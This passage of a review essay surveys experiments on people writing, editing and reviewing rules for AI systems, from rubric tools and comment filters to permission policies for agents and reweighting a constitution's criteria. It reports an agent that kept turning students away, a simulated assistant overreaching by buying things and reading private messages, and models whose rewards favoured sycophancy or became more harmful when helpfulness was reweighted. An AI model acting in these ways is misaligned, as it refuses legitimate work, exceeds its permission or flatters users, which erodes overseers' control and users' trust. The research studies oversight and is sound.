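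People accepted inferred rules just as readily in *Maru* (2026), which tested a system that arranges a user interface according to layout rules. Users accepted 88 of the 94 inferred rules they gave feedback on. The stakes were low, and most of the rules may well have been right, since the system had inferred them from the users' own behaviour. A greater concern for rule review is that even a good editor helps little if people seldom open it. Only 3% of the rules that users created or changed came from editing the rules panel by hand. The rest came from ordinary use of the interface and from typed requests.

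### What happened when researchers supplied the rules

Chopra and colleagues also tested Attune without any users, on records that experts had already scored: 86 patients, 500 essays and 500 products that a shop might return for the search "upholstered bed". They compared it with an ordinary scoring prompt that a program called GEPA had improved using the same information. The table shows how often each system's score matched the experts' score exactly.

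| Task and system | Task description only | One example per score | Target share for each score | Dataset's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, prompt | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Attune | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Essays, prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Essays, Attune | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Products, prompt | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Products, Attune | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

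With the rules, Attune's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.86 on triage, from 0.18 to 0.58 on essays and from 0.56 to 0.62 on products, and it beat the ordinary prompt on all three tasks. The triage result is the most convincing, because always guessing the most common score would be right for only about 38% of patients. But the rules raised the ordinary prompt's accuracy on triage even more, by 42 percentage points compared with Attune's 26, so a good set of rules helped a lot however the system received it.

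The essay result is much less impressive than it looks. About 52% of the essays had a score of 4, so a program that gave every essay a 4 would have been right about 52% of the time, close to Attune's 58%. Attune did slightly better than 58% when it received no rules and only learned how many essays should get each score. Much of the improvement may therefore come from matching the overall spread of scores, which takes little understanding of any particular essay.

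The researchers both entered and reworded the rules. In the triage dataset, a score of 4 means that a patient is unlikely to survive. For Attune, they changed this to a score of 4 for unresponsive patients, which is easier to match to its criteria. The prompt started from the dataset's wording, so the two systems didn't receive quite the same help. The test shows that Attune acts on the rules it receives and that good rules bring its scores closer to those of experts. Chopra and colleagues don't report how accurate the eight experts' final scores were, so it's unknown whether the experts' edits helped.

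### Criteria drift

A reviewer might approve a list of rules and then change her mind when she sees the system apply them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to judge a system's outputs, but they also work out their criteria by judging the outputs.

They observed it in nine people who build products with language models. The participants had to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer, and the participants edited the list and graded answers as good or bad. As with Attune, they liked the suggestions but removed some and added one or two of their own.

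While grading, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of error they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Two participants graded some answers before choosing criteria and found this very useful. One who hadn't said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

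Even a careful review is therefore incomplete if it ends before anyone has seen the system act. The head of the research group whose agent kept turning students away found her missing rule the same way.

Drift doesn't always improve the criteria, though. Shankar and colleagues report that participants reinterpreted criteria partly to fit what the model tended to produce. This does little harm when the output is a list of names. But if a care robot enters bedrooms without knocking in most of its simulated runs, a reviewer who gets used to this might relax the rule from "always knock" to "usually knock", which would fit the robot's behaviour better but protect the resident less.

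Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because a new model or prompt produces new outputs for people to react to. Their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, too little time to tell whether criteria change more slowly with use. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists who rated AI-generated ideas in two rounds also changed their criteria between rounds, although familiarity with the idea they rated twice may explain some of the change.

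There is some evidence that letting people choose the criteria helps. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an older tool that chooses criteria without human input. For a model that wrote product descriptions, checks based on four criteria chosen by people caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the older tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a second task, involving medical transcripts, EvalGen caught the same share of bad outputs as the older tool with three checks instead of five. The researchers chose the criteria and decided which outputs were bad, so this is not an independent test of the criteria.

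The standards people write down may also differ from the ones they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model score business proposals the way each of nine experts had. Adding an expert's written criteria to a description of their background made the model match that expert less often in seven cases and more often in one. The average loss was about three percentage points. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of what they wrote may have been rationalisation. The technique for altering the model may also have handled long descriptions badly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer's rules capture how that reviewer would judge real cases.

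### Writing rules from a map of behaviour

If people discover their standards by looking at behaviour, it makes sense to show them the behaviour before they write rules. *AI Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool, Policy Projector, that does this with a map. Each dot is a case, which consists of a model input and its output, and similar cases lie close together. Users group cases into concepts, such as "medical advice", and write if-then rules about them. For example, a rule might say that if a text contains medical advice and an endorsement, the model should remove the endorsement and add a source.

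In *Policy Maps* (2024), a fuller account of the tool, 12 people who work on AI safety at Apple used it to write rules for a model that summarises emails and text messages. They first looked for gaps in a list of harms that they knew from their work, and four found none. With the map, all 12 found gaps beyond those they had named. They always used the map second, so the extra time may explain some of the new gaps they found.

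The 12 participants wrote 24 rules and defined 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct. Reviewers of the same system can therefore produce very different rules, although the researchers encouraged this by asking for personal views. A company that relies on one reviewer would get only a small part of what the 12 participants found.

The editor could only join conditions with "and", which sometimes prevented people from writing the rule they meant. One participant wanted to let threats through with a warning, because a person in danger needs to know about them. The rule was supposed to cover a threat combined with any of three things: violent content, graphic violence or violence between people. The saved rule required a message to contain all of these at once, so it would have missed most of the messages it was meant to cover. The researchers later added "or" and "not".

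They also tested whether a rule could change the model's output. For five concepts that participants had wanted to suppress, such as name-calling, they trained a small adjustment to the model on up to five examples that one of them had written. With five examples, the share of summaries containing the unwanted concept fell from 72% to 31%, as measured by another language model. The study didn't measure whether the 24 rules would have improved the summaries overall.

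### Dragging weights in a loan model

In an older experiment, people edited a model's weights without seeing the results. For *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues showed 388 members of the public a model that accepted or rejected loan applications using 26 weighted attributes. Participants could inspect an application, mark the decision as fair or unfair, and drag bars to change how much each attribute counted.

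The model was biased against foreigners. Nakao and colleagues measured this by disparate impact:

$$DI = \frac{\text{share of foreign applicants accepted}}{\text{share of citizens accepted}}$$

A value of 1 means equal acceptance rates, and a value below 0.8 counts as discrimination under a threshold from US law. The model's value was 0.718.

Of the 388 participants, 230 changed weights, on about four applications each on average. When Nakao and colleagues averaged the suggested weights for each application and recalculated the decisions, disparate impact rose to 0.814, just above the threshold. But this method changed the weights only for the applications that people had edited, so it resembles correcting individual decisions more than changing a general rule.

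They then built a separate model from each participant's average weights, which is closer to what a single reviewer does. Half of these 230 models were fairer than the original by this measure, averaging 0.91, and half were less fair, averaging 0.63.

The two halves didn't differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ in the weights for attributes such as credit risk and type of loan, which must have affected foreigners and citizens differently. Participants could hardly have predicted this from the weights, and the software didn't show them what their changes did. Nobody had asked them to equalise acceptance rates either. Many judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan, so some of those who lowered disparate impact may have made the model fairer by their own standard.

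*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) describes two later studies with a different loan model, one of them with 66 members of the public. Feedback on individual decisions could again improve some measures of fairness.

### Features that would help reviewers

These studies suggest that rule editors such as the one in Principles2Plan should show each rule next to cases it applies to. All eight experts who used Attune clicked on criteria to see which records matched them, and that is how they caught the model scoring essays by their optimism. The mental health experts who helped design *PolicyPad* (2025), an editor for rules about chatbots, came to want the same thing. They started with a shared document and a chatbot beside it, then asked for a set of example conversations to test, and then asked for those examples inside the document, next to the rules. An editor for a care robot could show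 the rule about falls beside several simulated falls, including one in which the person is unconscious.

Reviewers also need to see what an edit would change before they accept it. People in the loan experiment did badly without such a preview. In Attune, the assistant presents a plan before it changes anything, and the lawyer said this made the changes feel predictable. The preview has to cover more than the case that prompted the edit, because a change that fixes one decision can spoil others. PolicyPad produces new answers to all its example conversations whenever someone saves the rules, and users can compare them with the answers under earlier versions.

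People should be able to edit what a term means as well as the rule that contains it. Attune let the experts add and delete criteria but not redefine them. One expert spent time working out what the model counted as a "relevant example", and several deleted criteria to add them again with new definitions. The same problem arose in EvalGen, where two participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted "#Nike" ignored, while the other wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which suited only the second. In Policy Projector, a human annotator judged that about a third of the texts the software matched to a concept didn't belong there. An editor that showed reviewers a few borderline matches for each term would expose such misunderstandings early.

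Finally, a rule editor should keep the cases a reviewer has judged and test every later version of the rules on them. The surgeon found that even four or five scored patients were useful for checking whether a change had helped. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a more formal version in which a language model drafts a rule. A program then runs the rule on stored cases and reports any that used to pass and now fail, and a person decides whether to adopt it. The model never sees the cases, so it can't tailor the rule's wording to them.

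Stored cases also offer some protection against the bad kind of criteria drift. If the reviewer decides how the robot should behave in a few situations before seeing what it does, relaxing the knocking rule later will contradict one of those verdicts. The reviewer may still have good reasons to change the verdict, but will have to change it deliberately.

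## Controlled experiments with people who write or edit rules

Nobody measured whether the eight experts' edits in Attune improved its scores, and the trial of SLEEC-LLM had only two small groups. Larger controlled experiments exist, but most involve chatbots, essays or filters for online comments, and none had experts edit ethical rules that a model had drafted for a robot.

### Turning reactions into principles

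People often dislike an answer before they can explain what is wrong with it. *ConstitutionMaker* (2023) presents a tool that helps users turn these reactions into rules. A user talks to a chatbot, sees three answers at each turn, and praises, criticises or rewrites one of them. The tool suggests reasons for the praise or criticism, and a language model turns the chosen reason into a principle that the user can edit. When a travel chatbot immediately produced a seven-day itinerary for Japan, one participant complained that it had ignored the user's interests. The model turned this into a rule to ask about people's interests before giving them an itinerary.

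Fourteen employees of a technology company used this tool for one chatbot and a reduced version for another. The reduced version showed one answer at a time, and participants had to write every principle themselves. They wrote an average of 6.8 principles with the full tool and 4.4 with the reduced one. They also rated the full tool higher for helping them write rules that guided the chatbot effectively (5.8 out of 7, against 4.0). The experiment didn't measure whether the principles or the chatbots' behavior improved, so it provides no evidence on the three questions about improvement.

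People relied on the model's suggested reasons more for praise than for criticism. Of the 40 principles that began as praise, 37 came from a reason the model had suggested. Of the 28 that began as criticism, only 8 did, and people wrote the other 20 reasons themselves. People may accept a machine's reasons for praise more readily than its reasons for criticism, or the model may have been worse at finding faults.

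### Detailed feedback on a rubric

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback helps people write better criteria. Their tool of the same name helps people build a rubric, which here means a table of weighted criteria with a description of each performance level. GPT-4.1 then scores the rubric against a "rubric of rubrics" that covers whether the criteria fit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the language is descriptive. Users can click on a score to see why it wasn't lower or higher. They can also ask for an improved version of the whole rubric and adopt it with one click.

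The experiment had 36 participants, 12 in each of three groups. Each participant built two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for public speaking. All three groups received feedback, but at different levels of detail.

| Feedback on the rubric | Average final score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An overall score and a general comment | 78.4 |
| A score for each criterion, without reasons | 79.7 |
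| A score for each criterion, with reasons and examples of better versions | 86.3 |

In this experiment, a language model judged whether the final rubrics were better, using the same standard it had used to advise people while they worked. Participants with iRULER could see the model's criteria in detail and adopt a rubric it had written, so part of the seven-point gain may come from the model scoring its own work favorably. Scoring without the detailed standard gave a similar gap (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8), but it also relied on a language model. Two English tutors checked the model's scores for essays, but no person checked its scores for rubrics.

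In a separate experiment, 48 people revised essays with the same three kinds of feedback. The average essay improved by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with scores alone and 16.2 with a general comment, although the difference between iRULER and scores alone was not statistically significant. These numbers are more credible because the tutors' total scores agreed closely with the model's (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the experiment tested feedback on writing rather than the editing of rules, since nobody wrote or edited any criteria. Two groups saw a published rubric that they couldn't change, and the general-comment group saw no rubric.

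Only six people completed the whole process of writing a rubric, using it to revise a text and then changing the rubric, and there was no comparison group. One of them noticed that the model was correcting grammar under "organisation" and decided to limit that criterion to structure. From the first round to the last, the average score rose by 7.5 points for the rubrics and 10.5 for the texts.

The gain in the texts' scores is hard to interpret because the rubrics were changing too. iRULER scores a text by taking a weighted sum of the levels it reaches and dividing by the number of levels in the rubric. The lowest level counts as 1 and the weights add up to 100, so a text at the lowest level on every criterion scores 17 if the rubric has six levels and 33 if it has three. A user can therefore raise a weak text's score by removing levels from the rubric, without editing the text.

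### Whether a filter does what its author wants

When people write rules for a personal filter, researchers can ask them which comments they want removed and count how often the filter's decisions match their answers. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the filter removes most of the unwanted comments and few others.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples to train a program, writing keyword rules, and describing the unwanted comments to a language model in ordinary language.

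Descriptions worked best, with an F1 score 0.105 higher than keyword rules and 0.141 higher than labelling. They caught more of the unwanted comments, although overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the methods. On average, people reached 95% of their best score with descriptions within five minutes and then made little progress. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments rather than make existing ones more precise, and many found refining harder. The experts who repaired SLEEC rules also added rules far more often than they refined them.

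These results don't count against rules in general, because the keyword rules were much cruder than a rule such as "open the curtains unless the user is undressed", which is closer to the descriptions people gave the language model.

In older research, people edited the words or attributes that a learning program used to make decisions. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. Such edits usually take less effort than labelling examples, but they don't reliably improve the program. The loan experiment's results were also mixed, with half the edited models becoming fairer to foreigners and half less fair.

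*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) comes closer to the whole process of rule review. In this experiment, 16 university students in South Korea edited policies that told a language model which comments to remove from a website. Each student used a plain editor for one website and a tool with more help for another. The tool works in five steps:

1. A language model generates comments that the current policy is likely to handle badly.
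2. The user marks the system's decisions as correct or incorrect and gives a reason for each mistake, or picks one that the model suggests.
3. The model generates three similar comments, so the user can check whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The model proposes a change to the policy, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. The system applies the new policy to every saved comment and shows the old and new decisions side by side.

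After ten minutes of editing, the students labelled 20 real comments they hadn't used while editing. The system's decisions matched their labels better when it applied policies written with the tool (average F1 score 0.69) than policies written in the plain editor (0.56). The policies written with the tool were also longer (111 words against 81), and 9 of the 16 included examples, compared with 2 of the 16 from the plain editor. The difference in F1 is statistically significant, but it is based on few people and few comments.

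The experiment also tested whether the system followed the edits. With the tool, students' final policies changed an average of 4.25 of the 20 decisions made under the starting policy, and every student changed at least one. With the plain editor, the average was 3.25, and four students changed none despite ten minutes of editing. The difference between the averages was not statistically significant.

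In simulations that replaced the students with fixed if-then rules, one round of editing raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with the full process, but only to 43% without the reasons and the similar comments. This suggests that the tool helped because students could try a change on similar comments instead of basing it on a single mistake. Over eight rounds, accuracy reached about 59% and levelled off.

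In both filter experiments, the person who wrote the rules also provided the standard. That makes sense for a filter on someone's own feed, but less so for a policy that governs a whole website.

### Edited plans compared with unedited ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared machine-written drafts with edited ones, but the drafts were plans instead of normative rules. A language model wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card or booking a trip, and an agent carried them out in a simulation. Of the 248 participants, 121 could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan before the agent started, while the rest could not edit it. About half of each group could correct the agent while it worked.

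The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent achieved the right result. Ranges in the table cover both the people who could correct the agent during the task and those who couldn't.

| Task | Quality of the draft | Quality after editing | Correct results, unedited | Correct results, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
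| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, mostly because people damaged plans that were already good. It helped with the first task, where the draft put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them, though at most 13% of the edited plans for that task led to the right result. On the fourth task, editing a perfect plan significantly reduced the share of correct results.

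In the sixth task, the draft plan was perfect, but the agent often picked a trip that didn't match the request. People who could intervene during the task got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't, whether or not they had edited the plan.

This experiment tested whether editing improves the machine's rules and whether it improves the machine's behavior, judging both by standards the participants didn't set. It found no consistent benefit. But the participants were members of the public recruited online, and each task had a right answer that the model often found without help. An expert reviewing rules about privacy or falls might know things the model doesn't, and so have more to contribute. A reviewer who edits a good rule set just to feel useful could still do harm.

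### Standing rules compared with approving every action

Setting rules in advance spares people from approving actions one at a time, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that such rules gave people less protection.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks and were classed as overreach.

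Some participants approved or denied every action. Others saw only the actions that a language model had not automatically approved. Before the day began, the rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
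|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Decisions during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Automated review still relied on participants to judge overreach, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to them.

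The standing rules did so badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them when it asked. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. "Never" rules blocked 31 more, so 31 of the 46 overreach actions handled without asking were blocked. Participants chose their own rules, so many of those blocks may reflect more cautious people.

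It is harder to explain why people who had set rules approved so much more when the assistant asked. Selection could explain some of the gap, because participants who chose "never" for private information were no longer asked about it, so those still answering these questions were more permissive. But selection can't explain why the group let through more overreach in total. Setting rules may have made people feel protected and so less careful, but the experiment can't establish this.

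Another weakness is that Yan recruited some of the people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. In the original randomised sample, however, the gap between this group and the group that approved every action was larger, at 25.0 points.

The researcher, not the participants, decided in advance which actions were overreach, and that standard is debatable. All 31 people in the standing-rules group whom the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and some travellers may have wanted the $12 insurance. But participants also went against their own earlier views. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an overreach action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

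People reviewing generated rules may not choose "ask" as often as these participants did. The participants had to turn four broad categories into rules without knowing what the assistant would do, and a "never" rule would have blocked a required purchase along with the unwanted ones. A model's draft can contain narrower rules with conditions and exceptions, which are easier to commit to. Any rule that the reviewer leaves alone also still takes effect. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers would catch a bad rule in a draft, because participants weren't given one.

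The weakness of a rule that only refers a decision to someone else probably does carry over. Baum and colleagues have good reasons for wanting agents to stop and ask in some situations, but a reviewer who approves such a rule should consider who will answer and how carefully. Reviewers also shouldn't treat a feeling of control as evidence that the rules work, because participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

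### Whether people approve what a machine proposes

A common objection to rule review is that people will approve whatever the machine drafts. Accepting a machine's suggestions without enough checking is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

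*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. In rule review, a reviewer could make the first error by approving a harmful rule and the second by failing to notice that a necessary rule is missing.

The plan-editing experiment supports the objection. Three of the six draft plans were flawed, and at most 27% of participants in any group correctly judged how far to trust them. Being able to edit the plans did not significantly change this. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. Most rules that a language model writes also look plausible.

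In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people more or less careful when they check an AI system's suggestions. The 2,784 participants checked suggested figures on greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them more likely to accept wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

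This implies that asking reviewers to give written reasons for every change makes approval the easiest option. An organisation that wants written reasons could also ask for them when a reviewer keeps an important rule.

AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above or below 25%. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong, because many of the assessments came with good advice. Time pressure didn't change how often experts were misled, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

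*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Their rates of automation bias were only 9.0% and 3.9%. But the experiment tested only errors of commission, and a reviewer who distrusts machines might delete good rules and still not notice that one is missing.

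Expertise also seems to help when people do tasks from their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies where they did. This is encouraging for reviewers chosen for their expertise, but it may not apply fully to rule review. For example, a nurse is used to deciding what to do for a patient who has fallen, but not to checking forty rules for a robot.

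The main reply to the objection is that a better interface can make people more careful. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier findings that people rely on AI less blindly if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Before opening the model's draft, a reviewer could therefore write down the most important rules she expects, or say what the robot should do in several situations. Comparing her notes with the draft might also expose missing rules, which a list of suggestions can't do.

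Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely on AI too much, and they reduce over-reliance mainly when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent reason beside each rule, like those in Principles2Plan, may therefore reassure reviewers more than it informs them. Showing a simulated fall beside the rule about falls gives the reviewer something to check. None of these experiments tried such measures on a machine-drafted set of ethical rules, so the reply is plausible but untested for such rules.

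### Reviewing precedents instead of rules

Another response is to have people review decisions in particular cases instead of general rules. People may find it easier to say what a robot should have done for one resident than to write a rule that covers every resident. A past decision also contains details that a rule leaves out.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, developed a method modeled on courts' use of precedents. For each new case, a program retrieves the most similar past cases by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their text. A person or a language model then marks which are similar enough to serve as precedents, and the decisions in those cases determine the new one. For example, if a resident fell and didn't answer the robot, the robot might retrieve 15 earlier falls, discard those in which the resident was talking, and do what was judged right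 in the rest.

They compared this method with written guidelines among 95 participants in five groups. Members of three Reddit forums decided whether to keep or remove comments from their own forum. The other two groups rated how toxic social media posts were. The correct answers were the decisions or ratings already on record for each group. Language models did the same tasks, also with either precedents or guidelines. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines, in percentage points.

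| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, people who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Forum for judging personal disputes | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In the first four groups, these large gains depended on making the precedents binding. The verdicts that participants in these groups reached themselves after looking at the past cases were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. In the forum for personal disputes, binding precedents gave no significant benefit, but people who saw the past cases and then decided freely were 20.0 points more accurate than people who used the guidelines.

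In most groups, then, precedents helped because the person no longer made the final decision. People were better at recognising similar cases than at deciding what followed from them. Taking that decision away from people may be acceptable in comment moderation, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who values review as a way to keep a person in charge.

The comparison also favoured precedents. They came from the same records as the correct answers, so a method that copies past decisions had an advantage, and it would also have copied any bias in them. Nobody had revised the existing guidelines for the experiment. The results show that precedents can predict a group's decisions better than ordinary guidelines, but not that they would do better than rules an expert had carefully edited. The experiment also can't show whether the group's decisions were good.

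Precedents also have practical drawbacks. A new care robot has no past decisions to draw on, so someone would first have to judge many simulated ones. The program's accuracy was unpredictable when it retrieved only one or three cases. A reviewer who changes her mind about privacy can edit one rule, but with precedents she would have to find and reconsider every past case in which privacy mattered. Precedents also can't easily express an absolute ban, because there may be no case similar enough to trigger it.

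Chen and Zhang expect rules and verdicts on individual cases to complement each other, as they do in law. A reviewer could keep the rule about falls and attach her verdicts on several falls to it. The robot would follow the rule where its wording is clear, and otherwise follow her verdict on the most similar fall.

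## What changes in the system when its rules or weights are changed

A system's output changed when its rules or weights did, both in the simulated test of Attune and in the training of three small models with pairwise weights. Larger experiments confirm that behaviour follows the criteria and weights, but researchers or language models, rather than the people reviewing the rules, chose nearly all the changes. The main exception is a study in intensive care, where clinicians judged machine-made rules for predicting death.

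### From a constitution to a set of weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model split Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. Each describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and comes with a scoring scale, notes for the grader and the passage it is based on. One criterion covers responses to clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

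A higher score on a criterion always had to mean more of the same behaviour, or its weight would have no clear effect. "Political balance" did not meet this requirement, because an answer that argues both sides well and one that argues neither are equally balanced. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with separate criteria for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments.

A grader can't judge sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, from a single answer, because praise may be deserved. For this criterion, the grader also gets a fresh answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the judgement differs between the two answers.

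Most of the 329 criteria rarely applied to the questions in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 that they planned to reweight or whose scores varied enough to tell answers apart.

They didn't set the starting weights by hand. They gave each of three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) the full constitution and several candidate answers to a question, and asked which answer fitted the constitution best. They then removed that answer and asked again about the rest, until they had a complete ranking. The same model also scored every answer on the 89 criteria. The reward $r(y)$ for an answer $y$ is the weighted sum of its scores, and the probability that the model picks $y$ from the remaining candidates $C$ is

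$$P(y \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{r(y')}}$$

The starting weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable. They therefore describe the preferences the model seemed to show when given the constitution, which may not match what the people who wrote it wanted.

Gaebler and colleagues trained a model to imitate the highest-reward candidate answer to each question in a new set. Changing a weight affects the model only if it changes which answers have the highest reward. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three answers to a dangerous request as the weight on helpfulness rises.

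| Answer | Starting reward | Helpfulness score | Reward with 0.25 added to the weight | Reward with 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vague answer | 1.7 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The preferred answer is the refusal at first, then the vague answer, then the full one. As with the car at the toll, a small change in weight may not change the result in a particular case. But the switch happens at a different weight for each question, so a model trained on a thousand questions changes more gradually.

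### What the new weights did

The first experiment used 2,000 questions about US politics. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. Another language model then rated the trained models' answers from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). All three models became more conservative as the weight on conservative arguments rose, even on seven groups of topics left out of training, including abortion and guns. Changing the weights could make Gemma and Qwen at least as liberal or as conservative as any existing model in the comparison.

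In the second experiment, the researchers raised the weights on four criteria for helpfulness and did not change any criterion about harm. They tested the models on 200 harmful requests of the kinds used in training and 200 of other kinds, such as requests involving psychological harm. All three models became more helpful and more harmful on both sets.

A reviewer could easily have missed this danger. The four criteria included "care grounded in the user's situation" and treating the user as an intelligent adult, which few people would expect to make a model more willing to help with a harmful request. They had this effect because Gaebler and colleagues chose requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. On ordinary requests, the same change might have looked like a pure improvement.

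In the sycophancy test, the models rated the same text out of five after the user said they liked it and again after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the ratings measures how far the user's opinion sways the model. Gemma's starting weight for sycophancy was positive, so its reward favoured sycophantic answers even though the constitution discourages them. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.

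Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty that substantially reduced the difference in all three models. They trained the models only on poems and mathematical solutions, but the models also became less sycophantic about written arguments. With the strongest penalties, the models were less swayed by the user's opinion than the existing models they were compared with.

Some sycophancy remained even at the highest setting, which puts low sycophancy first in a strict priority order. Gaebler and colleagues partly blame imprecise grading, because no penalty can remove a flattering answer that the grader wrongly gives a low sycophancy score.

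Gemma's positive weight is a strong reason to let people inspect weights as well as text. The constitution's wording was right, so someone who reviewed only the text would have found nothing to correct.

The changes had few side effects. Shifting the models' political lean barely changed their harmfulness, although raising helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed mostly stable across the weight settings, but some trained models scored below the originals. Gaebler and colleagues trained each model only once per setting. They also chose from a fixed set of candidate answers, which gave the models little chance to find loopholes in the criteria.

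Another experiment showed that a list of criteria also limits what a system can learn. The models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues altered the training preferences to favour the stereotypical job increasingly often. Models trained with ordinary reward models, which learn from preferences without named criteria, picked up the bias. Models trained with the criteria changed little, because the criterion for discrimination measures whether a person's gender affects the answer but not which gender benefits. This limit protects against biased data, but it also prevents a reviewer from directly rewarding or penalising a behaviour that no criterion describes.

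These experiments give good evidence that changing a weight changes behaviour in the intended direction. They are better evidence of this than training a model on an entirely new constitution, such as one written by the public, because that changes many principles at once. But the researchers chose every change, and the same method can make a model more or less harmful, so the experiments can't show whether experts would choose good weights.

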